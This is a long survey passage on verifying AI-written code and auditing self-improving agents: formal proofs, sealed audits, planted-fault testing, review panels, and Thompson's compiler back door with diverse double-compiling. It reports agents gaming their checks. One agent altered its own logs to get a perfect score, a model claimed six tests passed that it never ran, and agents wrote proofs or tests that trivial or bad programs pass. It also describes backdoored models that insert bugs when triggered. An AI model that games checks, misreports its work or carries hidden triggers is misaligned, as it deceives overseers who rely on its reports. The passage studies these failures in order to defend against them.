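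*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes less obvious gaps of this kind in AI-written proofs for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. The specification for a program that had to split text at white space recognised four white-space characters, whereas Python recognises 29. Another program had to find a number's largest prime factor. The proof showed that the program agreed with a mathematical summary of its computation, but nobody had proved that the summary gave the largest prime factor. An early version of the researchers' rules for Python also gave 1 as the remainder when 7 is divided by −3, where Python gives −2, so a proof based on that rule would have applied to a language slightly different from Python.

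The researchers then tested whether an AI auditor could detect such gaps. For each of 12 exercises, they prepared one sound package and one with a planted defect. Each package contained a program, a specification and a proof. The proofs used K, a system for reasoning from a formal definition of a programming language, while Lean checked leftover mathematical lemmas elsewhere in the project. The proof checker accepted all 24 proofs, so its results did not distinguish the sound packages from the defective ones.

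The defects were of four kinds, with three examples of each:

- The specification asked too little of the result.
- An added rule replaced part of the program's execution without justification.
- The proof didn't match the program.
- The definition of the programming language was wrong.

In one package, the added rule skipped over an incorrect program and simply supplied the answer that the specification required.

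GPT-5.6 Sol audited each package in a fresh session with access to tools, but without the labels, the other version of the package or the generator's explanations. It found 10 of the 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound packages. In the other two cases, the provider ran out of capacity before the auditor could report, and a retry found both defects. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate after the retry is 76% to 100%.

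This is far better than the near-chance performance that Cuadron and Gupta measured when models reviewed ordinary code. Part of the reason may be that a formal specification gives the auditor something precise to compare with the request. But Zhai and colleagues planted the defects themselves and chose exercises that were easy to inspect, and one of them checked the labels. Their audit also still relies on a model to judge whether the specification meets the request, because the proof checker only checks the code against the specification.

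Some gaps are easier to catch mechanically. In another test, Zhai and colleagues gave agents short programs and asked them to write specifications and prove them. Some agents restricted the proof to inputs of zero or less, for which the program's loop never runs. A script rejected those answers by checking whether each specification covered a list of required inputs.

### What AI systems have proved about software

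Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, noted in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026) that Anthropic's agents had written a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks, but that AI could not yet prove it correct. AI has since helped to verify substantial pieces of software, though mostly ones with a clear mathematical definition of success.

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. That would also be true if compression and decompression both left the data unchanged, but other proofs cover the compression format itself.

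kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had a Claude agent attack lean-zip with fuzzers and sanitisers, after removing the theorems so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code. It did find two bugs outside the reach of the proofs. A malformed archive could crash a part of the program that nobody had verified, and it could also trigger a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. The result is good evidence for the proofs, and it also shows why developers should keep fuzzing after they have one.

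In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) verified cryptographic code that is already in use. Tools translated the code from Rust into Lean, mathematical libraries supplied the specifications, and two AI systems completed the proofs. Lean's kernel checked every proof, so a mistake by the AI systems could not get a false theorem accepted. But the theorems are about the translated code, so they apply to the original Rust code only if the translation is correct.

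*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) extends AI-written proofs, which no person reviews, down to the design of a chip. Lean's kernel checks the step from the specification to the generated design. Other tools check later steps, because no public tool could bring general hardware designs into Lean. A different agent built each of the three checkers in this chain, and the checkers disagreed twice before the developers reconciled them.

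Success rates depend heavily on the task. In Zhai and colleagues' test with short programs, the model GPT-5.6 Luna produced an acceptable specification and proof in 107 of 124 attempts (86%) without special guidance. When the researchers swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that a minus sign meant addition, the success rate fell to 73 of 124 (59%). The model seems to have relied partly on the symbols' usual meanings, but the checker used the definitions it was given and rejected the resulting errors.

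The same researchers report success on all 164 HumanEval exercises. But AI audits gave the final verdicts, and experts had diagnosed failures on those exercises throughout the campaign, so the score doesn't predict performance on new ones. At an earlier stage, an agent that had to write its own definition of Python passed the audit on only 23 exercises.

The researchers also applied their method to Optimism, a system built on the Ethereum blockchain. They had an agent prove that the system refuses six operations while it is paused. For withdrawals, the agent's first proofs covered only an empty list of inputs. Like the sorting example, they were correct but left out every case that mattered. After two rounds of feedback, the proofs covered lists of up to ten items, and people reviewed the result.

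### A gatekeeper that demands a proof

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a much broader use of proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In their scheme, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification within that model. A gatekeeper built this way would let an AI system's output through only after checking the accompanying proof. This resembles proof-carrying code, but the proven property can concern the outside world as well as the program.

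Critics reply that such specifications are unattainable. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody has a complete enough description of the human body, for example, or good enough measurements of its current state, to prove that a new molecule won't hurt anyone. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* identifies the same gap even for software, because a safety proof applies to a model of how the program runs. If the real machine behaves differently, the proof remains valid but the program may not be safe. Ghanem notes that the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof of correctness, acknowledged this by listing their assumptions about the hardware, the compiler and the start-up code.

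Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models will be imperfect. They allow for weaker guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm, and for models that include uncertainty about the world. But a limit calculated from a model can be wrong if the model leaves out something important.

The objection is strong for systems that act on people or the physical world, but weaker for a deployment gate, because many useful properties of code concern only the program. In the earlier example, an agent's edit caused a crashed test to count as a passed one. "If any test crashes, the run reports a failure" is a short specification that needs no model of society or human biology. A gatekeeper could require a proof that the test program meets this specification before any edit to it takes effect. This would prevent that kind of damage, whether accidental or deliberate, though it wouldn't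 show that the tests were any good.

These tools remove the dependence on the generator's blind spots for the properties they cover, but it matters who writes the specification. A generator that treats every fourth year as a leap year can write the function, specify that it returns true exactly when the year is divisible by four, and prove that it does. The proof will be valid, but the function will wrongly return true for 2100, which is not a leap year.

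## Keeping the audit out of reach of the system it judges

A generator that writes its own specification can "prove" incorrect code correct by writing a specification that the code satisfies. An agent that rewrites itself poses a harder problem, because the tests used to select its changes may be part of the program it is rewriting. It can change those tests, or learn from repeated attempts what they don't check. It can also improve until every new version passes, at which point the tests no longer distinguish better versions from worse ones.

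### A perfect score without a repair

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with tests, because in practice nobody can prove that, say, a new search tool will help an agent. The system starts with one coding agent, which reads the logs of its past attempts, chooses a feature to add and edits its own code. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and archives those that can still edit code. In later rounds it can build on any archived agent, but it favours those with high scores. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20%. The agents could not change the archive or the rule for choosing which agent to build on.

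In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to fix a fault in the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running anything. In one case it reported six passing tests when it had run none. The researchers scored each new agent from 0 to 2 on how well it prevented these false reports. One agent reached 1.67 by legitimate means. Another scored 2.0 by changing what its program recorded, which removed the evidence the checker relied on but left the fault in place.

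Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents and told them to leave those records alone. Hiding the code helped, since agents gamed the score more often when they could read it. But the checker relied on a log that the agent's own program wrote, so an agent could defeat the checker without seeing its code. The damage resembles the invented case in which an edit makes crashed tests count as passed. To prevent it, an auditor has to collect its own evidence as well as keep its methods secret.

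The researchers noticed the trick because they kept and inspected every change. They also ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits, and they suggest giving such systems a part that can evaluate and halt the rest, and that the agent can't modify.

### Agents that write their own tests

The agents in that experiment had no permission to alter the measurement. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that do. They gave each agent a weak program for playing an Atari video game and a set of tests for it, both of which the agent could rewrite over ten rounds. After each round, the agent saw the program's score on those tests, a self-score between 0 and 1. The researchers separately measured how well the program played in 30 complete games that the agent never saw. These games also behaved slightly differently,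 for example by sometimes repeating the player's last move.

Seven models each worked on five games, producing 35 final programs. All 35 had self-scores of at least 0.70, yet 15 played worse than a program that presses buttons at random. GPT-5.5 finished with a perfect self-score in every game, but its *Seaquest* program scored 0 points, while random play averages 68.

The 15 failures varied somewhat in severity. Six of the programs lost at *Pong* by the maximum 21 points, but random play loses by 20.7 on average, so they were hardly worse than random. The other nine fell further short of random play. Still, a self-score of 1.00 for a program that lost by 21 points shows that the self-score was almost meaningless.

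Some agents never found a good way to play and wrote tests that a bad program could pass. Others found a good strategy but later lost it. In one run on *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Throughout the run, the program passed nearly all of the tests the agent had written. The agent may not have been cheating, because its tests may share the program's mistakes about how the ball moves.

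Guo and colleagues then tried two restrictions on the agent's tests. One allowed only edits that made the tests stricter. The other required the new program to beat a trivial one. With either restriction, four of six models had a lower average *Breakout* score than without it. An agent can make its tests stricter about situations that seldom arise in the real game, and almost any program beats a trivial one. Neither restriction requires the new program to play as well as the one it replaces.

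### A sealed audit, step by step

The researchers' own remedy makes that comparison, and keeps it away from the agent. Each round works as follows:

1. The agent submits a new program and new tests.
2. The agent's tests produce a self-score, which has no effect on the decision.
3. A fixed program outside the agent runs the current version and the new version on hidden game instances. Their average scores are *b* for the current version and *c* for the new one.
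4. The outside program accepts the new version if *c* ≥ *b* − δ, where δ is a small allowance for chance.
5. The agent learns only whether the answer was "accept" or "reject". After a rejection, the outside program keeps the old version and its old tests.

The allowance δ is the larger of a fixed minimum and a fixed percentage of *b*. If the current version scores 20 and the percentage is 10%, δ is 2 and a new version needs at least 18. Without an allowance, the audit would reject many harmless changes after an unlucky game. But the allowance is measured from each newly accepted version, so small losses can add up. Five accepted changes that each lose 10% would take the score from 20 to 11.8. A developer could prevent this by also comparing each new version with the best earlier one.

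The audit relies only on the game's own scoring, with no AI model or human judge. The researchers' final measurement uses different game instances from the audit, so the final scores fairly test whether the audit worked. The table gives the average final score on *Breakout* over three runs. A human player scores about 30.

| Model | No protection | Own tests with rollback | Sealed audit | Same audit, scores disclosed |
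|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

Every model did better with the sealed audit than with no protection. Gemini-3-Flash rose from 7.9 to 30.0, a gap much larger than the variation between its runs. In three other games, the audit improved the final score in nine of twelve comparisons, left two unchanged and lowered one slightly.

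In the last column, the agent also learned the audit scores after a rejection. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro scored 12.7 with this disclosure and 35.1 without it, but the best and worst of its three sealed runs were 52 points apart, so one lucky run may account for much of the gap. Disclosure made little difference for Gemini. The consistency across models is better evidence that secrecy helps. The sealed version scored higher for five models and tied for the sixth. If secrecy made no difference, the sealed version would win all five untied comparisons only about 3% of the time.

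### Why even a short answer gives something away

Machine-learning competitions have the same difficulty. The organiser scores entries on hidden data, and entrants submit repeatedly. Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that entrants can begin to fit their models to the hidden data. An entrant who keeps every random tweak that raises the score will climb the leaderboard without getting better at the task.

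*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, analyses the problem by counting the sequences of answers an entrant could receive. Ten accept-or-reject answers can form at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. An agent that bases its next move on those answers can therefore end up with at most 1,024 different programs, and the hidden test has to be accurate for all of them. If each answer is instead a score with 1,000 possible values, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences. For 95% confidence that the final program's pass rate on the hidden cases is within 10 percentage points of its true rate, a standard worst-case formula requires about 530 hidden cases with accept-or-reject answers and about 3,600 with scores.

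Blum and Hardt's method reveals a new score only when an entry beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. This greatly reduces the number of possible sequences of scores, but *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that exploits the best scores the method reveals. Guo and colleagues' audit never reveals a score, and its allowance for chance hides the effect of very small changes. Still, an agent that submits thousands of versions to the same hidden cases will learn something about them, so a long-running audit needs fresh cases from time to time.

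### How much of the gain needs an outside audit?

The sealed audit combines secret outside evidence with rollback after a rejection. The number of attempts varied between arrangements in the main experiment, so Guo and colleagues ran a smaller experiment, using four models, in which every arrangement got the same number. The average final score on *Breakout* was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided whether to roll back, and 15.4 with the sealed audit.

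Rollback based on the agent's own tests thus achieved about four fifths of the improvement. The remaining 1.5 points could be chance, since the experiment covered only four models. Rollback also preserved almost as much of what the agents had learned as the sealed audit did. Programs finished 6.9 points below their best score with no protection, 0.5 below it with rollback alone and 0.4 below it with the sealed audit. The researchers conclude that some outside signal is necessary, but this experiment supports rollback much more strongly than secrecy.

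Self-testing can also be more rigorous than it was in these experiments. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits its own weights in nightly sessions and tests each edit against the previous night's version. Both versions do the same tasks from the same random starting conditions. The agent then receives the difference between their results, along with its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. The system reports any difference within two standard errors as noise, so a gain of 3 points with a standard error of 2 would not count as an improvement.

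This stops an agent from reading meaning into lucky results on a few tasks, which it tends to do on its own. But an agent that tries enough edits will still get lucky. A useless edit has about a 2.3% chance of appearing clearly better, so 20 useless edits have a 37% chance of producing at least one that does. On the night the researchers describe in detail, the agent guarded against this by running another confirmation before submitting its edit.

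### What no gate can do

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any gate that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the share of good changes that the gate wrongly rejects, and β the share of bad changes that it wrongly accepts. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV.

TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the evidence looks for good and bad changes. It is the largest gap between the two in the probability of any observable event, so it is 0 if the evidence looks the same for both and 1 if it always distinguishes them. The proof starts from the gate's acceptance probabilities, which are 1 − α for good changes and β for bad ones. Acceptance depends only on the evidence, so these probabilities can't differ by more than TV.

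If TV is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or higher. Suppose the agent's tests pass for 95% of good changes and 75% of bad ones, and the gate has no other evidence. If the gate accepts every change that passes, it rejects 5% of good changes and accepts 75% of bad ones. Asking the agent to examine the same test results more carefully can't bring the total below 0.8.

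The bound doesn't establish how large TV is in practice. An agent's own tests may be quite informative, and the results with rollback suggest they sometimes were. The bound also doesn't show that this sealed audit is the best or smallest remedy. Outside evidence helps only if it distinguishes changes that work in real use from changes that don't, and hidden evidence can fail to do so.

That happened in a longer *Breakout* run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The second change that the audit accepted raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, but performance in the separate final measurement fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The worse version then became the standard for later comparisons. The audit rejected all 19 later attempts, which scored between 5.7 and 8.0, so it prevented further losses but never recovered the better version. Sealing the audit keeps the agent from tampering with the measurement, but a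 small sample of games can still be unrepresentative.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result about all automatic gates. If programs can be of any kind, no gate that always reaches a decision can both reject every change that isn't an improvement and never miss an available improvement. A gate can achieve the first alone by rejecting everything. The proof relies on specially constructed programs that refer to themselves, so it doesn't show how often a gate will go wrong on ordinary changes.

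### A review panel for an agent's own commits

Most changes to a working agent have no automatic score, unlike play in an Atari game. Ouroboros, an agent that develops its own code, sends its changes to a panel of AI reviewers instead. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) reports on one copy, called Hope, which had been running for 161 days by early August and had made 1,085 commits to its own program. Hope talks with people through channels such as email and voice calls, and decides for itself which of their complaints and suggestions to act on.

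Approval applies only to the exact change the panel reviewed, so any new edit cancels the review. The process first runs fixed checks and then computes a fingerprint of the proposed change, a short code like the digest in a CrossAudit receipt. After the panel finishes, the process computes the fingerprint again and aborts the commit if the two don't match. If too few reviewers respond, the process can't record the change as a clean pass.

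Some files have extra protection. They include the files that govern the agent and its "constitution", a list of principles that the reviewers use as their standard. One principle is that the operator can always shut down, roll back or replace the agent. The owner chooses among three modes:

- *Light* blocks all edits to the agent's own repository.
- *Advanced* allows ordinary edits but protects the governing files.
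- *Pro* allows edits to protected files too, if they pass review.

The operator keeps other controls outside the agent. The operator sets budgets and chooses AI models through a private channel, and the agent can't raise its spending limit with its ordinary tools. The choice of model matters for safety because an agent that switched to a less restricted model could change its behaviour without editing any code. A separate supervising program reads the stop command before the agent does and ends all the agent's processes. Razzhigaev and colleagues have no record of the agent resisting a shutdown.

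The panel is less securely separated from the agent. The review logic is part of the repository that the agent develops, so a panel could approve a change that weakens later reviews. The agent has already changed one kind of review. Its in-depth reviews of its own code kept failing because the material was too long for the model, so it wrote a new method for selecting files, which favours those that the rest of the program depends on most. The change seems sensible, and it went through review, but the agent now helps choose the evidence for a review of itself. Control over evidence let the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent earn its false score.

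The panel has recently blocked 63.5% of the agent's attempts to edit itself, so it doesn't approve everything, but the researchers don't report how many of the blocked changes were faulty or how many faulty ones passed. An agent can also try again. If the panel had a 63.5% chance of blocking a particular bad change on each attempt, independently of the others, at least one of three attempts would succeed 74% of the time. The agent also uses the reviewers' objections to plan later work. Detailed objections help it fix real faults, but they reveal much more about what the reviewers look for than a simple yes or no would.

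Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may share the agent's blind spots. The fingerprint can't help with this, because it establishes only which change the reviewers approved. In one of the owner's settings, the system also skips the broader review of how a change affects the whole repository.

### Auditors that evolve with the agent

An agent that improves against a fixed auditor for long enough may learn to satisfy it completely. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening when agents wrote scientific papers for a fixed AI reviewer. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set, so its verdicts could no longer guide improvement. The researchers propose letting the reviewer evolve too.

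The system divides its search into periods. Within each period, one frozen reviewer judges every agent by the same standard, while the system develops rival reviewers and tests them on an "anchor", a set of examples with known correct verdicts. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current reviewer only if it does better on the anchor. The system then erases the scores that depended on the old reviewer, because they no longer mean the same thing. The agents can edit almost everything, including the code that proposes edits, but not the program that does the scoring. The anchor and the scoring program therefore stay fixed when the reviewer changes.

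On a benchmark of long coding tasks, the best coding agent from this search passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for a search without an evolving reviewer, a difference of only two tasks. The evolving reviewer may not have caused even that difference, because the winning agent appeared after three changes of reviewer, when the reviewers were still approving nearly everything. Every reviewer before the last one accepted between 82% and 100% of patches that failed the benchmark's tests.

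The last reviewer accepted only 20.8% of failing patches, but it also accepted only 35.0% of passing ones. As an auditor, it would have a recall of 79% and a false-positive rate of 65%. Some of this was real progress, because on patches that both it and an earlier reviewer had judged, its balanced accuracy was 64%, compared with 52% for its predecessors.

The system's reward may have encouraged the harshness. After each change of reviewer, the system collected the patches that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. This was meant to correct leniency, but most of the patches that the early reviewers accepted had passed the tests, so the reward also favoured reviewers that rejected correct work.

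Iacob and colleagues recognise that the anchor limits the whole process. If it is weak or biased, successive reviewers can drift away from good judgment, and even a good anchor ties them to the kinds of mistake it contains. In *MetaShare*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) warn that faster self-improvement can amplify an evaluator's errors and leaves people less time to notice them. For example, if someone has marked the faulty leap-year function as correct in the anchor, the search will favour reviewers that accept it, because each new reviewer will have to do so to get full marks.

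## Who checks the auditor: planted faults, trusted builds and human authority

Whoever marks the examples in an anchor is in effect auditing the auditor, and can make mistakes too. If every check needed another check of the same kind, the series would never end, but developers can end it by using different kinds of checks. They can test the auditor on faults whose locations they already know, let outsiders rebuild its software and compare the results, and give a named person the authority to decide what the code should do and when to stop it.

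### Planting faults to estimate what an auditor misses

An auditor's findings don't show how many faults it missed, because nobody has a complete list of the real ones. A tester can instead measure how many known faults the auditor catches by planting them in ordinary changes, sending the changes through the audit and counting how many it reports. The tester knows where the planted faults are, so nobody else has to judge the result.

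Suppose the tester plants 50 faults and the auditor reports 40 of them, a recall of 80%. In the same batch of code it also finds 120 real faults. If it catches real faults at the same rate, the code contained 120 ÷ 0.8 = 150 of them, and the auditor missed 30. In general, if *m* is the miss rate on real faults,

faults missed = faults found × *m* ÷ (1 − *m*).

Now suppose the auditor misses this generator's faults three times as often as planted ones, so the coincident-failure ratio ρ is 3. Its miss rate on real faults is then 60% instead of 20%. The 120 faults it found are only 40% of a total of 300, and it missed 180. In both cases, the tester sees that the auditor found 40 of the 50 planted faults and 120 real ones, so the tester can't tell from the planted faults alone which case is true.

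Chance adds further uncertainty, because a score of 40 out of 50 is compatible with a true recall of about 67% to 89%. Even if ρ is 1, the auditor could have missed between 15 and 59 real faults.

The final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, used planted faults on a large scale. Ghanem reports that autonomous AI systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, as well as 18 real ones that nobody had known about. The formula suggests that they missed three other real ones. But the programs' developers had already missed the real vulnerabilities, so these were probably harder to find than the planted ones, and the AI systems may have missed well over three.

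### Which faults to plant

The result depends heavily on which faults are planted, and using only textbook bugs can make an auditor look perfect. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports experiments with five short Python functions, each containing one planted bug. Claude found all five in every run when they were textbook bugs, including an error in the century rule for leap years. With bugs that are hard to recognise without specialist knowledge of what the code is for, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model.

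Real bugs avoid some of this problem. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 past changes to open-source projects and 800 from one company's private code. People had confirmed a bug in each change, either during review or after it merged. The best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, reported 71.9% of the open-source bugs in its first five comments. The AI reviewers scored up to 25.5% lower on the private code, partly because more of its bugs required knowledge of the rest of the project to recognize. The researchers recommend that developers build a similar test from their own code.

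Such a collection still doesn't give ρ for a particular generator. Some of the changes date from as early as 2015, long before coding agents. To measure ρ, Ghanem proposes a collection that combines the generator's own faults, independently planted faults and matching code without faults. The tester has to identify the generator's faults without the auditor, using evidence such as hidden tests or failures in use. The measurement excludes any faults that these methods miss.

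The number of distinct faults matters more than the number of runs. An apparent result in Kwon's planted-defect study disappeared once the analysis accounted for repeated runs on the same eight cases. With so few cases, even five wins and no losses would not have met the usual standard for statistical significance, because chance produces a result that lopsided about 6% of the time.

Testing an auditor on accidental faults also reveals little about whether it would catch sabotage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a proposal by Chan and colleagues for "oversight red-teaming", in which a developer directs an AI system to sabotage its work and sees whether the usual checks catch the sabotage. Such a test should include attempts to mislead the reviewer, because Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers sometimes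 trust a misleading description of a change.

### Checking the clean items

To measure false positives, a tester needs code that is known to be correct, but code labelled correct can still contain mistakes. In Dong's test on scientific results, 8 of the auditor's 12 apparent false alarms pointed to real mistakes in supposedly clean reports. Leaving out those eight reports lowers the false-positive rate from 16% (12 of 74) to 6% (4 of 66).

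Dong found these mistakes because his study plan required reading every flag on a clean item. But if testers read only the flagged items, they won't see a "clean" item with a fault that the auditor also missed, and they will count the approval as correct. The corrections then always favour the auditor. A tester can avoid this by also reading a random sample of the clean items that the auditor approved.

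Passing tests are weak evidence that an item is clean. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of how Claude models review plausible but wrong patches, includes five patches whose faults no test exposed and only a close reading revealed. Items labeled faulty need checking too, because an auditor loses a point for approving a correct solution that was mislabeled. Dong cites an expert audit of SciCode, the benchmark behind some of his own tests, that found contradictory instructions and tests that rejected correct solutions.

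### Measuring again after every update

A measurement applies only to the versions of the two models that were tested. Yang and colleagues found that the best reviewer's score rose in five months from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5. An update can also make a reviewer worse. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, GPT-6 Astra judged fewer pairs of changes correctly than the older GPT-5.6.

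An update to the generator alone is easier to overlook. The auditor hasn't changed, so it will get the same score on the same planted faults. But the new generator may make different mistakes, which the auditor may be worse at finding. In the earlier example, ρ could rise from 1 to 3 and the number of missed faults from 30 to 180 while the auditor's score stayed at 40 out of 50.

Ghanem's advice to measure ρ again after either model changes applies to both cases. He also recommends that testers keep their collections secret and replace the items regularly, because a system that learns which faults to expect can score higher without auditing better.

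Fault planting ends the chain of auditors checking auditors by testing an auditor against a list of faults known in advance. Developers must still trust the people who chose the faults and labelled the clean items, and hope that the planted faults are representative of those the code generator makes.

### Why reading source code can't clear a program

An accurate auditor can still approve a dangerous program if the code it reads isn't the code that runs. Human and AI auditors usually read source code, but a computer runs an *executable*, which a program called a *compiler* produces from the source. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how a compromised compiler can make the executable behave differently from the source without leaving any sign in the source.

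He began with a harmless case. The compiler for the C language is itself written in C. Suppose its developers want it to translate `\v` into 11, the character code for a vertical tab. They write the number 11 into the compiler's source and compile it. The new compiler can translate `\v`, so they can now replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. The number no longer appears in the source, yet each compiler passes it on to the next one it builds.

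An attacker can hide a back door in the same way:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the login program and makes it accept a secret password.
2. The attacker adds more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions whenever somebody compiles it.
3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker restores the original source.

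The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but the installed compiler will keep putting the back door into every new version of either. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described the danger in 1974, after studying the security of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson carried out the attack on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed. He had also altered their disassembler, a tool for examining executables, to hide the change.

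Making the auditor better at reading source code would not help here. The auditor is itself a compiled program, so it could contain a back door too.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler developed a way to detect this attack from an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. *Diverse double-compiling* checks whether a compiler's executable really corresponds to its published source, with the help of a second compiler. In the simplest case, the compiler under suspicion, A, is supposed to have compiled itself from source *s*. The second compiler is T. The procedure is:

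1. Compile *s* with A, and confirm that the result is identical to A. This shows that the tester has the right source and settings, but a compromised compiler would pass too.
2. Compile *s* with T. Call the result B.
3. Compile *s* again, this time with B. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B will normally look nothing like A, because T and A turn the same source into different machine instructions, but it should behave like A. For example, two C compilers given a program that prints 2 + 2 will produce different executables that both print 4. Here, the program is a compiler, so its output is another executable. If *s* is A's true source, then A and B are versions of the same compiler and should produce identical output from *s*. Compiling *s* with A produces A itself, and compiling it with B produces C, so C should match A exactly.

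If A contains a hidden back door, C won't match A, because A wasn't used to produce B or C and so couldn't insert the back door into them.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- T, the computer that runs it and the program that compares the files contain nothing that would affect this particular test.
- T gives the same meaning as A to every feature of the language that *s* uses.
- The settings that affect the output are the same each time.
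- The compiler described by *s* always produces the same output from the same input. A compiler that writes the current time into its output would fail the comparison for an innocent reason.

The first assumption is weaker than it sounds, because T can even contain malicious code, provided that the code doesn't react to *s*. To escape detection, an attacker would also have to compromise T so that it produced the same hidden change. This is less likely if T has different developers, is much older than A or runs on a different kind of computer. T can also be slow and basic, since it only has to compile one program. A simple compiler is easier to verify, for the same reason that a small proof checker is.

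In his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler in industrial use, and a small one that contained a deliberate attack. His earlier test on tcc, a small C compiler, had run into trouble with how tcc handled certain kinds of number. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack.

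A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source. If the source contains a back door, the executable will too, and the two will still match. Somebody still has to read the source, but after a match, what they find there also applies to the program that runs.

### Builds that anyone can repeat

A build turns source code into a finished program. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate copies that are identical down to the last bit. Reproducible Builds' *What's in a build environment?* explains that the environment usually includes the tools, their versions and assumptions about the operating system.

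Suppose a company publishes the source and the executable of its auditing program. Three outside organisations each rebuild the executable from the source and compare the result with the published file. If an intruder had added code to the published file, the rebuilt copies would match one another but not that file. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* describes this kind of third-party consensus as a way to expose results that deserve a closer look.

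But all three organisations would use the same version of the same compiler. If that version already contained Thompson's attack, they would all produce the same compromised file and agree that it was correct. A developer who wants to rule out tampering therefore needs both repeated builds, which detect tampering with one builder's computer, and diverse double-compiling, which detects tampering with the compiler that all the builders share.

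### What carries over to an AI auditor

These methods work for much of an AI auditor. The program that collects a change, sends it to a model and computes the verdict is ordinary software, so outsiders can rebuild it. They can also compare its configuration, including the prompts, the written rules, the model version and the threshold for blocking a change. The configuration matters because even one added rule can have a large effect, as when it doubled CrossAudit's recall.

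An auditor can also let outsiders check its records. CrossAudit's receipts let them confirm that nobody has altered the findings, and its log keeps a fingerprint of the prompt for every model call. But these records can't show that the model would report the same findings again, because its answers vary between readings.

The model's trained weights, by contrast, have no readable source that explains what they will do. A digest can confirm that two parties have the same file of weights. Repeating the training exactly would establish that this data and this training program produce these weights, but not whether the model approves bad code under some unusual condition. Ghanem cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which a model learned to insert exploitable bugs when it saw a certain trigger, and kept doing so after safety training. As with Thompson's compiler, the source code of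 the program around such a model would show nothing wrong.

Diverse double-compiling has no counterpart for model weights either. It works because a compiler's source code determines how the compiler should behave, so two correct versions must agree. Training determines behaviour less tightly, so two separately written training programs would normally produce different models from the same data, and a difference wouldn't show that either had been compromised.

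Repeating the training also wouldn't make the auditor more independent of the generator. If both learned the same insecure habit from the same public code, a perfect repeat would reproduce that habit. Someone who deliberately corrupts public training data could also affect both models at once. Developers have to rely on behavioral tests to check the weights, and a test finds a hidden trigger only if the test happens to activate it.

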